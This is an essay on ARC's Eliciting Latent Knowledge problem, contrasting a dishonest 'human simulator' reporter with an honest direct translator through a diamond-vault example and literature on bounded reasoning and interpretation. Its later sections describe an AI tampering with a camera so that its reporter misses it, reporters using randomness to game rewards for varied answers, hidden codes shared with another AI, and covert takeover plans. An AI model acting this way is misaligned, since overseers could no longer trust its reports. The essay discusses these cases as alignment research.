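K φ means that the person knows φ, and the arrow means "if ... then". If the guard knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, then he knows ψ. Under a further rule, he knows everything the logic can prove.

Let d be "the diamond weighs 60 grams", w be "the stone on the pedestal weighs 52 grams", and t be "the stone on the pedestal isn't the diamond". One stone can't have two weights, so d and w together imply t, and we can count this among the things the logic can prove. The derivation then runs:

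1. K d, because he read the file.
2. K w, because he read the scale.
3. K(d → (w → t)), because he knows whatever the logic can prove.
4. K(w → t), from lines 1 and 3 by the closure axiom.
5. K t, from lines 2 and 4 by the closure axiom.

So the guard knows that the stone is a copy, and the same steps show that he believes it. Longer proofs only need more applications of the axiom, so a person knows every consequence of what he knows. This is the problem of logical omniscience. Anyone who knows the rules of arithmetic would have to know that 2^24,036,583 − 1, a number with over seven million digits, is prime.

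We can't delete the axiom and keep the rest, because if "w implies t" and w are both true in every situation the guard considers possible, then t is true in all of them too. To fix the problem, we have to change either what counts as a situation or what counts as knowing.

*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) notes that the problem extends beyond implication. For example, a person who knows φ would also have to know "φ or ψ" for any ψ, so the guard would know that the stone weighs 52 grams or the thief came by taxi. But a guard who drew no conclusions would be just as unrealistic. The paper therefore treats the task as finding the right balance between idealising people and crediting them with some ability to reason.

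Christiano's formula for the human simulator has the same defect. Here the observations, ω, include both numbers. If the guard trusts the file and the scale, those numbers couldn't both appear with the real diamond on the pedestal. HumanAnswer is therefore "it's gone", but the real guard would say it's there.

### Three ways to describe a person who misses a conclusion

In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella compare several approaches, including the logic of awareness, to modeling people who don't infer everything that follows from what they know. They argue that the right approach depends on why a person fails to make those inferences.

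One repair is to allow **impossible worlds**. The guard may think a situation is possible in which the diamond weighs 60 grams, the stone on the pedestal weighs 52 grams, and the stone is the diamond. No such situation could exist, but he hasn't looked at it closely enough to see why. Since t is false in it, he doesn't know t. Similarly, someone who can't tell whether a large number is prime can treat both answers as possible, although one of them is impossible.

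Impossible worlds can also represent the guard's confidence. He might put the chance that the diamond is there at 0.99, although his evidence rules it out. The awareness logic can't represent this, because it assigns his probabilities only to consistent situations. The stone is a copy in all of them, so the probability of a copy has to be 1.

But impossible worlds put almost no limits on what a person can believe. Halpern and Pucella show that a person's probabilities for a statement and its opposite no longer have to add up to 1, and that each only has to lie between 0 and 1. The approach can therefore describe any guard's beliefs after the fact, but it can't predict what a particular guard will believe until someone specifies which impossible situations he would accept. Halpern and Pucella sketch one way to do this, in which the person starts with a rough description of the situations and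 applies a quick test to remove the obviously impossible ones. With more effort, he can apply a stricter test. The guard might first check whether the picture looks right, then compare the log with the file, which would remove every situation in which the diamond is still there.

**Algorithmic knowledge** replaces situations with a procedure. A person knows φ if his procedure answers "yes" when given φ. It can also answer "no", or "?" if it can't settle the question. Suppose the guard compares each reading with the one before and concludes that the stone is a copy only if the weight has changed. Tonight his procedure wrongly answers "no". If the thief had come at midnight, the reading would have dropped from 60 to 52 and the same procedure would have answered "yes". An AI that knew the procedure could therefore predict his beliefs on nights unlike any it had seen.

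This works well when someone can specify the procedure. Halpern and Pucella give the example of an eavesdropper who can take messages apart and decrypt them if he has the key, but can't break a code. If nobody knows what method the eavesdropper uses, they suggest leaving the method out and representing only the uncertainty about whether he has read the message. An AI could likewise estimate from past records that 1 guard in 20 spots a wrong weight, without knowing how they do it.

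A third approach counts the **steps of reasoning**. Kurt Konolige's model, which Halpern and Pucella cite, starts from a fixed set of beliefs and adds whatever follows by a set of rules that may be incomplete. Kate Manne's follows a person's knowledge over time as he thinks. A simple version of the idea writes Kₙ φ for "the person can reach φ in at most n steps" and replaces the closure axiom with:

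Kₙ(φ → ψ) and Kₙ φ → Kₙ₊₁ ψ

Suppose the guard starts with d, w and the fact that one stone can't have two weights. In one step he infers "if the stone weighs 52 grams, it isn't the diamond", and in a second he infers "it isn't the diamond". So K₂ t is true, but K₁ t need not be.

This shows that he could reach the conclusion in two steps, but not that he will, because he could take other steps instead. If he has noticed 20 facts during the night, there are 190 pairs he could compare. If he compares 10 pairs at random, the chance that one of them is the pair of weights is 10 in 190, or about 5 per cent. If he used to be a jeweller and always checks weights, the chance is close to 100 per cent. The AI therefore needs to know which facts he tends to compare, as well as how much effort he makes.

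### Fitting a person's limits to his behaviour

The logics describe possible limits, but an AI would have to find out which ones a particular person has. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) tries to infer these limits from what people do. Its program takes a person's route through a small grid of streets with restaurants and infers what the person wants and believes, and how they plan.

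The person may have false beliefs, such as thinking a closed noodle shop is open. He may also be inconsistent over time. The program multiplies the value of a reward that is d days away by 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means more impatience. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 to him now, so he takes $100 today instead. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 to him now, and $100 in 30 days is worth only $3.23, so he plans to wait for the $110. On day 30, he changes his mind and takes the $100.

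A "naive" person doesn't foresee such changes. He sets off for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop he passes on the way. A "sophisticated" person knows he would give in, so he takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Like Baker and colleagues' model, the program infers the most probable combinations of wants, beliefs, impatience and foresight from the observed route.

In one test, a person chose doughnuts on two walks and the café on one. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that he preferred the café, because impatience could explain the doughnuts. A program that did not model impatience inferred that he preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54 per cent judged that he preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, which is hardly distinguishable from an even split. There was better evidence that the program matched people's inferences when people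 explained a single route in their own words. Their three most common types of explanation were also the program's three most probable.

This model could describe a guard who means to check the log against the file but puts it off every hour. Its agents can be ignorant and impatient, but they update their beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule, so the model couldn't describe a guard who knows both numbers and doesn't see what they imply.

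Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, come closer to the guard's problem. They assume that a person runs a search or calculation that he can stop at any point, and they infer from his choices how long he usually runs it, which is his inference budget. In the usual alternative, a Boltzmann model, he works out the best choice and then makes random errors, with worse choices less likely. The probability of each choice depends on how good it is, regardless of how hard it was to find.

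Suppose a guard has caught all 20 thefts that he could detect by comparing two facts, and missed all 20 that required him to combine three. A model with a single error rate for the guard would predict that he has an even chance of catching the next theft. A model that limits him to combining two facts would predict that he catches it if two facts are enough to detect it, and misses it otherwise.

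Jacob and colleagues tried three tasks. In the first, artificial agents looked between 1 and 20 moves ahead in a maze with five exits. In the second, people described one of three colours so that a partner could pick it out, and the budget was the number of rounds of "what will he think I mean?" The third used human chess games and a program that explores possible continuations, and the budget was the number of continuations it explored.

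| Task | What the model predicted | With an inferred budget | With the rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | The agent's next move | 44% | 20% |
| Colours, players grouped by skill | The colour the speaker meant | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Colours, games grouped by difficulty | The colour the speaker meant | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | The player's next move | 44.17% | 43.77% |

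The large gain in the maze shows only that the method can work, because Jacob and colleagues generated the routes with the same kind of agent that their model assumes. On human data, the gains are tiny or absent. The inferred budgets are more encouraging. They were larger for stronger chess players, against stronger opponents and in slower games, and the weakest players in the colour game seemed not to reason about their partner at all.

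A budget is also of little use without a search procedure for it to limit. Researchers can use existing good programs for chess, but nobody has a comparable program for the order in which a guard thinks about weights, visitors and phone calls.

### Can behaviour separate aims and beliefs from bad reasoning?

A guard who never raises the alarm when the weights disagree may want to protect the diamond but reason badly, or he may reason well and want it stolen. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't distinguish such cases.

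"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person by a reward function, R, which says how much he values each action in each situation, and a planner, p, which turns his values into behaviour. The planner contains all his biases and mistakes. If π is what he does in every situation, an explanation fits when p(R) = π. For any π and any R, some planner fits, because a planner can ignore R and always produce π. Watching him for longer wouldn't rule out any R, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what he would do in every situation.

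We can't learn whether the guard wants the diamond kept safe or stolen by choosing the simplest explanation of his behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that some absurd explanations are about as short as any can be. For example, the guard might want nothing and follow a fixed routine, or he might want, at every moment, to do exactly what he is doing. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite of similar length, in which he wants the reverse of everything and always plans badly for it.

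They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it must include the details of many human biases. If they are wrong, the sensible explanation might be as short as the others, but simplicity still wouldn't be a reason to prefer it.

The theorem is about wants, but much of it also applies to beliefs, with a person's premises in place of the reward function and his way of reasoning in place of the planner. For any premises and any answers, some way of reasoning leads from the premises to the answers, since he might ignore the premises and give those answers regardless. "The diamond is there" could come from a guard who reasons well but never read the scale, or from one who read it but didn't think about it.

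A poker example in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper shows that the same action can fit opposite wants and beliefs. Alice has a strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, and she calls. She may want the money and believe from the odds that she will win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and believe from his confident manner that he has the cards.

In practice, the problem seems less severe for beliefs, because an AI can often check someone's premises separately. The log in the guard's handwriting shows that he read "52", whereas there is no similar record of what he wants. The AI can also ask him what the scale showed, though the question might prompt him to think about it. In principle, his handwriting and reply are only more behaviour, and a strange enough mind could produce them without believing that the scale showed 52. We rule this out by assuming that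 people generally believe what they carefully write down. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative", and think people must share many of them, because people often agree about who is being irrational.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. It shows that, under certain assumptions, their choices reveal exactly how they weigh one kind of mistake against the other, even if they don't decide optimally. Uncertainty can make this easier. If a guard who decides optimally raises the alarm when he thinks the chance of theft is 30 per cent, but not when he thinks it is 20 per cent, he must consider a missed theft between 2.3 and 4 times as bad as a false alarm. His choices would reveal much less if he were always nearly certain whether there was a theft. But this calculation uses his probabilities,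 which an AI reporting his beliefs is trying to find out.

A human simulator that only has to predict answers may not need to separate premises from reasoning. If it had seen the guard in every situation, all the explanations that fit his answers would give the same predictions. With less data, explanations that fit can predict different answers in new situations. If he never reads the scale, he will miss a drop in weight at midnight, but if he compares each reading with the last one, he will catch it. An AI that reports what he believes or knows has to choose between explanations even when they predict the same words.

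### Theory or simulation?

Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about how people work out what someone else, such as the guard, would conclude from his premises. According to the **theory-theory**, we use a body of general knowledge about minds, much of it unconscious, such as "people who want something and see a safe way to get it usually take it". According to the **simulation theory**, which Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman defended, we pretend to have the other person's beliefs and wants, reason from them, and attribute the result to that person. ARC's human simulator could use either method, since its name describes only what it reports.

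Simulation seems to require less knowledge than a psychological theory. We can predict how the guard will answer "what is 60 minus 52?" by doing the subtraction ourselves and assuming that he will do the same. A theory would have to repeat everything we know about arithmetic as claims about how people reason.

Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols replied that if we used our own minds as a model, we should be able to predict the mind's quirks without already knowing about them. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, people who had chosen their own lottery ticket wanted several times as much money for it as people who had been handed one. Stich and Nichols pointed out that people who hear about the experiment don't usually expect this result. These people seem to consult a theory of how people behave that leaves out this effect. Simulationists can answer that imagining the choice of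 a ticket is a poor substitute for choosing one, so the simulation starts from the wrong inputs.

The lottery experiment is less of a problem for Heal, whose main claim is about reasoning from one thought to another. Nichols and Stich later accepted that we probably predict other people's inferences by using our own ability to infer, but they kept a role for theory elsewhere.

Heal argues that a person's conclusions depend on which of his beliefs he applies to a question, and that almost any belief might be relevant to almost any question. An insurance file or a van parked outside can be relevant to whether a stone is real. To predict his conclusions from a theory alone, we would need a general theory of what is relevant to what, for every subject people think about. Nobody has such a theory, and Heal doubts that there could be one. But we can usually tell what is relevant by thinking about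 the subject ourselves, so she argues that this is how we predict other people's thinking.

The argument works well for a guard who compares the two weights and calls the police. To predict this, the AI has to recognize that the weights matter, which requires knowledge of stones and scales as well as guards. The argument works less well for a guard who misses the connection. If the AI starts from his premises and reasons as well as it can, it will conclude that the stone is a copy and wrongly attribute that conclusion to him. Simulation then makes the same mistake as the standard logic of knowledge. To avoid this mistake, the AI needs facts about him, such as what he usually checks and how tired he is. A language model imitating someone less capable than itself faces the same difficulty.

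Heal's argument may also apply only partly to a learned system. People may be unable to write down a general theory of relevance, but a network trained on enough human reasoning might learn to predict which facts people connect. The chess results offer a small test of this. A network that Jacob and colleagues trained to imitate human moves predicted 42.06 per cent of them without searching through possible continuations. Adding a search of fixed length raised this only slightly, to 43.64 per cent.

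This doesn't refute Heal, since the network was trained on about six million moves and presumably learned a lot about chess from them. A system that predicts people's conclusions on many subjects probably has to know a lot about those subjects, but it may not have to reason about them the way it would to reach its own conclusions.

### A reporter that reasons better than any person

Christiano and colleagues describe a dishonest reporter that doesn't have the guard's trouble with inference. This reporter gets the labels right when an operator tampers with the camera and then labels the scenes himself.

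They picture a person's understanding of the world as a Bayes net, a diagram of variables and their dependencies used to calculate probabilities. The operator and the observer have the same net, but the observer works through only a little of it. The dishonest reporter enters the video, the actions and the predicted footage into the human net and works out as much as it can with the computing power available, since perfect calculation in a large net would take far too long. It checks all hundred weaknesses and finds the one the operator used.

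If it does this well enough, it will get one of the operator's labels wrong only when the predictor has missed the tampering. The direct translator would get that label wrong too, so none of the labels favour honesty.

This reporter is close to the ideally careful person in Christiano's formula, and to the person in standard epistemic logic who knows everything that follows from what he knows. It doesn't simulate any actual person. Given the two weights, it would say the stone is a copy, while the guard would say the diamond is there. It needs only the concepts people use and their assumptions about how the world works, not a model of the guard's habits, his tiredness or the number of inferences he can make.

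Those assumptions can be incomplete. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that relies on a fact about transistors, the tiny switches in a computer chip. The camera's memory becomes corrupted under conditions that look harmless to people, through physics that no person understands. The human net contains nothing that connects those conditions to tampering, so no amount of inference within it will reveal the attack.

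| What happens | Reporter that imitates the observer | Reporter with the best inference in human concepts | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | Theft | Theft | Theft |
| The operator exploits weakness 9, and the observer doesn't think of it | No tampering | Tampering | Tampering |
| The AI exploits physics that people don't understand | No tampering | No tampering | Tampering |

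In the last case, better inference can make a person more confident in the wrong answer. The observer who checked three weaknesses and remembered the other 97 still gave tampering about a 0.97 per cent chance. The better reasoner checks all hundred, finds that nobody has used any of them, and lowers the chance to zero. People could add a variable for "a weakness nobody has thought of", but the doubt it left would be the same whether or not the transistor attack had happened, because nothing in the net would distinguish nights with the attack from nights without it.

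Teaching people the missing physics would let them label this attack correctly. Christiano and colleagues consider using AI assistants to speed up such learning, but doubt that it would keep pace with the predictor. The predictor learns by gradient descent, the automatic adjustment of a network to reduce its errors, and this may take much less computing than finding the same facts in a form that people can follow. The researchers compare a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second model might take far more computing to train. A reporter could then reason as well as possible from everything people had learned and still miss an attack that relied on something only the predictor had learned.

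## What honest reporting must model instead, and which model is cheaper to learn

A direct translator would report the transistor attack that no person understands. But when the owner asks whether anyone tampered with the camera, the translator can answer "yes" only if it has learned that people would call this memory corruption tampering. So an honest reporter also needs a model of people. That model can leave out what the guard has seen, noticed and inferred, but it has to include what people's words refer to.

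In Christiano's formula for the honest answer, most of this knowledge is in c, the map from the AI's description of events to a human one.

### From coordinates to "in the robber's pack"

Christiano and colleagues describe a small part of such a map for a predictor that records what is at every position (x, y, z). The reporter searches the positions until it finds the diamond, then reports which of the person's options, such as "inside the vault" or "inside a robber's pack", covers that position.

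Suppose the vault is 5 metres long, 5 metres wide and 3 metres high, with one corner at (0, 0, 0). Before the theft, the diamond is at (2, 3, 1). The reporter can check that this is inside the vault with six comparisons, two for each coordinate. On the night of the theft, the diamond is at (40, 12, 1), in a pack on the thief's back. The pack moves, so the reporter can't use fixed limits to check whether the diamond is inside it. It has to model which arrangements of matter people call a pack, and which people they call robbers. If the thief is still in the vault when the owner asks, both "inside the vault" and "inside a robber's pack" are true, and a helpful reporter would also have to predict that the owner wants to hear about the pack.

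None of this uses the guard's footage. If the guard and the thief use words the same way, the same map works for both, even though they disagree about where the diamond is.

A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake has plainly stolen it, but some cases have no clear answer, such as when someone replaces its carbon atoms one at a time over many years. Christiano and colleagues set these unclear cases aside and count a reporter as failing only when its answer is unambiguously wrong.

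They also admit that they can't say precisely what the map should do, or even why we should expect one to exist. Their intuition is that the AI's model and the person's model both predict well because each corresponds to the same reality. Combining the two correspondences should then give a map from one model to the other. This is an assumption, although the right map is obvious in some invented worlds.

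The blog post *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* describes one such world. It came out of a week's work with Christiano, and its author calls it incomplete. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The AI in the post knows the state of every cell, while people see only how many cells are alive in each large square. People think in terms of "still life", which stays as it is, "soup", which changes unpredictably, and "gliders", which move diagonally. Each corresponds to certain patterns of cells, so an honest reporter can look for those patterns.

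Suppose someone designs a soup that keeps the number of live cells in each square constant. People will take it for still life, and if they have built protective walls out of still life, an attacker can get through unnoticed. The honest reporter should call it soup, as people would if they could see the cells.

### When the two models divide up the world differently

An *ontology mismatch* occurs when the AI's model of the world contains different things from the person's. In the usual example, people think about solid objects, while an AI might model atoms. Christiano and colleagues find this example useful but don't expect the problem to arise this way. An AI might instead use broader concepts than people have. For instance, it could predict what a society will do from principles about how ideas spread, without modeling any individual's beliefs.

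Christiano and colleagues worry most about mismatches too messy to describe in either way. Researchers who look inside a large language model recognise some of its computations but fail to recognise many others. Christiano and colleagues think such models may mostly use human concepts that researchers haven't found yet. They think it equally possible that some of the computation has no short explanation in human terms, and that this will get worse as models improve.

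One response is for people to adopt the AI's model of the world. In a speculative method called imitative generalization, a program searches for the changes to people's model that would most improve their predictions, and people then label scenes using the improved model. This could catch the transistor attack if the changes left concepts such as "diamond" and "robber" intact. But the model that predicts best may have no variable for a diamond. People using it could forecast the camera picture accurately and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the vault.

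Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing us the program that runs our universe. Discovering the program ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but finding the part of it that corresponds to a diamond might take only a few years, and the right match might seem obvious once we found it. They want a procedure that recognises the right match for any model, but they don't have one.

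A natural test of the map is whether it is consistent over time. Translating the AI's state into human terms and then predicting the next moment should give the same result as letting the AI predict first and translating afterwards. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* points out that a useless map can pass this test. A map that turns every state into an empty grid always passes, because an empty grid stays empty. Labelled answers would rule out that particular map, but any training method that rewards agreement over time also rewards describing the world in whichever human terms are most predictable, such as labelling soup as gliders.

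### What the map leaves out

A correct map still loses information. In one of Christiano's examples, the AI keeps track of bacteria and the person has no concept of them. The map preserves the fact that Alice is sick but not which bacteria are where, so her illness seems to the person to come and go at random. If the person didn't have the concept of sickness either, Alice's cough would be unexplained noise. The map may also have to approximate. If Alice has unusual bacteria in her lungs that will never harm her, neither "sick" nor "not sick" describes her well.

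The human simulator omits whatever the observations don't reveal, even things people have a word for, such as a theft, while the direct translator omits only what people have no way to express.

That could still be serious. Christiano imagines a plan that uses tiny machines people don't know about, which could easily overpower them. Translated into human terms, the plan seems to leave people in control. He first thought this would be a severe problem, then came to think it probably wasn't, because events people don't understand can harm them only through consequences they do understand, and an honest reporter can describe those consequences. The description may be baffling, but it would at least warn people. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* gives the example of an AI telling someone that a sandcastle is about to appear in their bedroom.

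This reply is weaker where the consequences look ordinary. The machines might slightly bias events in someone's brain and, over several years, change what that person wants. Christiano and colleagues accept that the kind of honest reporting they want would not distinguish such a plan from chance, and they hope to deal with subtle manipulation by other means.

### Can we work out what someone means without knowing what he believes?

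A guard looks at a glass copy of a diamond and says "there's the diamond". He may be using "diamond" for a particular stone, in which case he is wrong about what he is looking at, or for anything that looks like that, in which case he is right. We need to know what he believes to learn what he means, but we can't learn his beliefs from his words without knowing what the words mean.

Donald Davidson called this problem *radical interpretation*. His interpreter has to work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings together, without a dictionary or any prior knowledge of the person. Davidson developed the idea from his teacher W. V. O. Quine, who had imagined a translator whose only evidence was a speaker's behaviour and surroundings. Quine concluded that no translation is uniquely correct, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*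 explains.

If Quine is right, there may be several equally good versions of c. Disagreement among them over cases like the diamond with replaced atoms would hardly matter, but a version that counted anything that looks like the diamond on camera as the diamond would be a serious problem. A reporter using that version would answer "yes" after the swap, just as a human simulator does.

Interpreters usually narrow the choice with a *principle of charity*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides Davidson's version into correspondence, roughly the assumption that a stranger is right about obvious things, and coherence, the assumption that the stranger's beliefs mostly fit together. Siantonas (2023), a doctoral thesis, traces the principle to Neil Wilson, who named it. Wilson considered a man who makes several statements about "Caesar", such as that Caesar conquered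 Gaul, and proposed that the name refers to whoever makes the most of them true.

Wilson's rule picks the wrong meaning if it is applied mechanically to the guard. Suppose he has said "the diamond's there" on 100 nights, and on one of them the pedestal held a copy. Then 99 of his statements are true if "diamond" means the stone, but all 100 are true if it means whatever produces that picture on the screen, so the rule picks the second meaning.

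Richard Grandy's 1973 *principle of humanity* avoids this. The interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs and desires are connected intelligibly to each other and to the world, and attributes to him what she thinks she would believe and want in his circumstances. Anyone in the guard's position would have been fooled by the copy, so his one false statement is no reason to reject the ordinary meaning of "diamond". His later response to hearing about the swap, "so that wasn't the diamond", supports that meaning, because it would be a strange remark if "diamond" referred to the picture.

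To apply Grandy's principle, though, the interpreter has to consider what the guard saw and what a person would conclude from it. Like Heal's predictor, she uses her own mind to do this. It seems that nobody can assign concepts to people without assuming something about their beliefs and mistakes.

The assumptions needn't be detailed. Trainers who label only easy scenes already assume that the labellers are right about those scenes, which is a form of charity. Those labels don't distinguish a diamond from an image of one, but people also talk about mistakes. They tell stories about forgeries, take stones to jewellers for testing, and withdraw claims when the results show they were wrong. A system that learns from such talk has evidence that "diamond" doesn't mean "looks like a diamond". Once it has the concept, it can apply it to a particular vault without working out what the guard thinks.

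A system can have a concept without using it to answer a question. For example, a human simulator might predict perfectly how people talk about forgeries and still answer the owner's question from what the footage shows.

### Which reporter takes less to describe?

If the labels fit both reporters equally well, training may settle on the simpler one. No one has proved which one is simpler. Christiano and colleagues approach the question as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which the method would produce a dishonest reporter. The breaker's situation only has to be possible, so a good counterexample shows that a method can fail but not how often it would.

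The builder's case for honesty starts by comparing what each reporter must contain. The human simulator needs the person's whole model, including how its parts depend on each other, along with a way to reason with that model and a way to extract the predicted video from the predictor. The direct translator needs only a way to identify how each human concept appears in the predictor. It doesn't need to represent how likely people think thefts are, or what they think thieves do next.

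The difference is larger if trainers want an answer to only one question. A translator that reports only the diamond's location needs a few concepts, while a simulator needs most of the human model to answer the same question, because almost anything a person knows might affect their answer. So the builder proposes penalising complexity, for example by pushing the reporter's internal numbers towards zero during training.

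The breaker replies that the map may keep growing as the predictor grows, while the human model stays the same size. Suppose, for illustration, that the human model takes 10 million numbers to store and the map takes 1 number for every 100 in the predictor.

| Numbers in the predictor | Numbers in the concept map | Numbers in the human model | Simpler reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 million | 10 million | Direct translator |
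| 1 billion | 10 million | 10 million | Neither |
| 100 billion | 1 billion | 10 million | Human simulator |

The third column is constant because people don't change when developers build a larger predictor. The growth in the second column is only a plausible guess. Christiano and colleagues support it with the example of an AI that has to say how many people are in a room. The map is short if the AI's model describes solid objects, longer if it describes molecules, and longer still if it describes atoms or fields. They concede that this progression isn't realistic and can't continue forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. If the map stopped growing at 5 million numbers, the translator would stay simpler at every size in the table.

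They also work through a version in the Game of Life. To a person, a spaceship is "a thing of about this size that moves in a straight line", which is a short description even if the spaceship contains a million cells. The translator has to recognise the actual pattern, and they assume that storing it takes space in proportion to the number of cells. Given their assumptions about how the complexity of the translator and the simulator grows, the simulator must eventually be simpler. But a large pattern can have a short description if it is regular, like wallpaper, so the assumption about storage won't hold for every object.

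The simulator may be even easier to learn than these comparisons suggest. A predictor that forecasts videos with people in them already needs a good model of people, and the reporter could reuse it. Christiano and colleagues think this is almost inevitable if the predictor and reporter are trained together. They don't focus on this reuse because, even if trainers prevented it, the reporter could still learn its own model of people.

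*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* assumes that any reporter has to learn the human model because the questions come in human terms. The simulator then needs hardly anything more, while the translator also needs the map. Christiano's formula doesn't quite support this assumption. An honest answer requires the person's categories and language but not his probabilities, so the translator could leave out much of the human model. How much it could leave out depends on how far concepts can be separated from beliefs. If Grandy is right, a learner needs some idea of people's mistakes to acquire the concept of a diamond, but the finished reporter may not need to keep that knowledge.

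The builder also suggests measuring the size of the predictor and the reporter together. A map of how human concepts appear in the predictor is also a partial description of the predictor, so some of the numbers in the map could serve both, and the total might be smaller with an honest reporter than with a simulator. This stops working when the predictor is enormous but easy to describe. A simulation of atoms, for example, might have a vast number of variables that all follow the same few laws, in which case the map could shorten its description by almost nothing.

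Real networks offer some evidence that the map can be short. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites Burns and colleagues, who found "linear directions" inside language models that carry information about truth. To read such a direction, a program multiplies each of the model's internal numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results, which is about as simple as a map could be. But Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated sentences, which shows that a rule that works on one set of sentences may not be the concept that people have.

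### Which reporter takes less time to run?

Trainers could penalise slow reporters instead of complicated ones. The human simulator has to reason from the video through the person's model to answer a single question, whereas the translator might only have to look up the answer.

A large enough predictor could also reverse this, making the translator slower than the simulator. Suppose the simulator takes 1 billion steps to reason in the human model, and the translator has to read 1 in every 1,000 of the predictor's variables, at one step each. The translator needs 100 million steps if the predictor has 100 billion variables, a tenth as many as the simulator, but 10 billion steps if it has 10 trillion variables, ten times as many as the simulator.

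But the translator has an advantage that might grow as the predictor does. The predictor has already worked out what is happening before anyone asks a question, so the translator can use that result, while the simulator has to start again from the video. Suppose any of a million sequences of events could have led to the picture on the screen, and the predictor has identified the right one. The simulator would have to search for the sequence that the translator can get directly from the predictor. If trainers filled the training set with scenes like this, honesty might be the quicker way to match the labels.

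Christiano and colleagues reply that the training scenes may not contain such hard searches. Problems like decrypting a message without the key don't help, because the predictor can't solve them either, so the honest reporter would do no better than the simulator. The trainers need enough scenes that are hard to work out from the video but that the predictor has worked out and someone can label correctly, and nobody has shown how to produce them.

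Christiano and colleagues consider this the most promising penalty they had discussed so far, and say they can't rule out a clever set of scenes that would make it work. Honesty wouldn't have to be the fastest method on every question. If the fastest reporter used direct translation as one of several tricks, trainers might be able to extract just that part.

### A robber who steals only if nobody will notice

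Trainers could also penalize the reporter according to how much of the predictor's computation must finish before the reporter can answer. Suppose the predictor models the night's events in order and produces the video at the end. A robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and hours later the screen rips. An honest reporter can say that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor reaches the theft. A human simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the screen will rip, because that determines what a person watching the video would conclude.

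Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding up the work the predictor does before the reporter answers and the work the reporter does. If they counted only the predictor's work, the reporter could read only the starting conditions and redo all the predictions itself.

This penalty can still favour dishonesty. Their counterexample is a very careful robber who first makes the camera show a safe diamond whatever happens. He takes the diamond only if he is sure nobody will be able to tell. The times below are invented.

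| Time | What the predictor has just worked out | What a person will believe at 3:00 | What will be true at 3:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | The robber fixes the camera picture | The diamond is there | Not yet clear |
| 1:30 | He checks for anything that could expose him | The diamond is there | Not yet clear |
| 2:00 | He takes the diamond and leaves | The diamond is there | The diamond is gone |

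Suppose the predictor starts at midnight and each simulated hour takes 100 units of computing. The owner asks whether the diamond will be there at 3:00. An honest reporter needs the simulation to reach the theft at 2:00, which takes 200 units. Another reporter follows the rule "say yes as soon as you can show that the diamond will be there or that a person will believe it is". It can stop at 1:00, after 100 units, and answer yes.

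Training could produce this rule if it ever saves time without causing a wrong label. On one training night, it might be clear by 1:00 that the picture will look normal, but not until 2:00 that a jammed door keeps the thief out. The correct label is "yes", and the dishonest rule reaches it 100 units sooner.

Simple arithmetic shows that the rule takes less computation on these nights, but it is less certain that a real reporter would find it. Searching for arguments about what people will believe also takes computation, so the search is worthwhile only if the predictor's next steps would take enough computation to follow. Christiano and colleagues expect this to be true for a very large predictor. They add that the robber may not be necessary. If the vault's AI chooses plans that its reporter approves, it may tamper with the camera in this way itself, because the reporter misses this kind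 of tampering.

### Rewarding varied answers

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new proposals, received 197 and paid out $274,000. By definition, a human simulator gives the same answers about worlds with identical footage, at least if it doesn't answer at random. Several entrants therefore suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, for example by basing the reward on how hard the answers are to predict or how much they change with the predictor's internal state.

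The Alignment Research Center replied that a simulator can vary its answers without conveying any information. It works out which courses of events a person would consider possible, then picks one arbitrarily, using the predictor's internal state as a random seed.

Suppose the picture flickers on some nights, and a person watching would think there was a 30 per cent chance of theft. Trainers leave these nights out of the labelled data because nobody is sure what happened. The simulator takes the last two digits of some number inside the predictor and reports a theft if they are below 30. If thefts happen on 10 per cent of these nights, an honest reporter reports a theft on 10 per cent of them and the simulator on 30 per cent. The simulator's answers are harder to guess, so it gets the larger reward, although the digits have nothing to do with the diamond.

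This shows that variety alone doesn't guarantee honesty. The claim that training would favour the randomising simulator also assumes that simulating people is much simpler or quicker than translating, and the comparisons of size and speed didn't settle whether it is. The best proposals of this kind received honourable mentions.

Some entrants proposed giving the reporter's answers to another AI and rewarding the reporter if they helped that AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Arbitrary answers chosen by a random seed might be hard to use for such a task. But a dishonest reporter could agree on a code with the other AI and hide information in its choice of words. If trainers prevented that, it could hide the information in its answers to questions that the footage leaves open. The Alignment Research Center awarded prizes to proposals that only this last strategy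 would defeat, because it isn't clear that a reporter could carry it out with a reasonable amount of computing.

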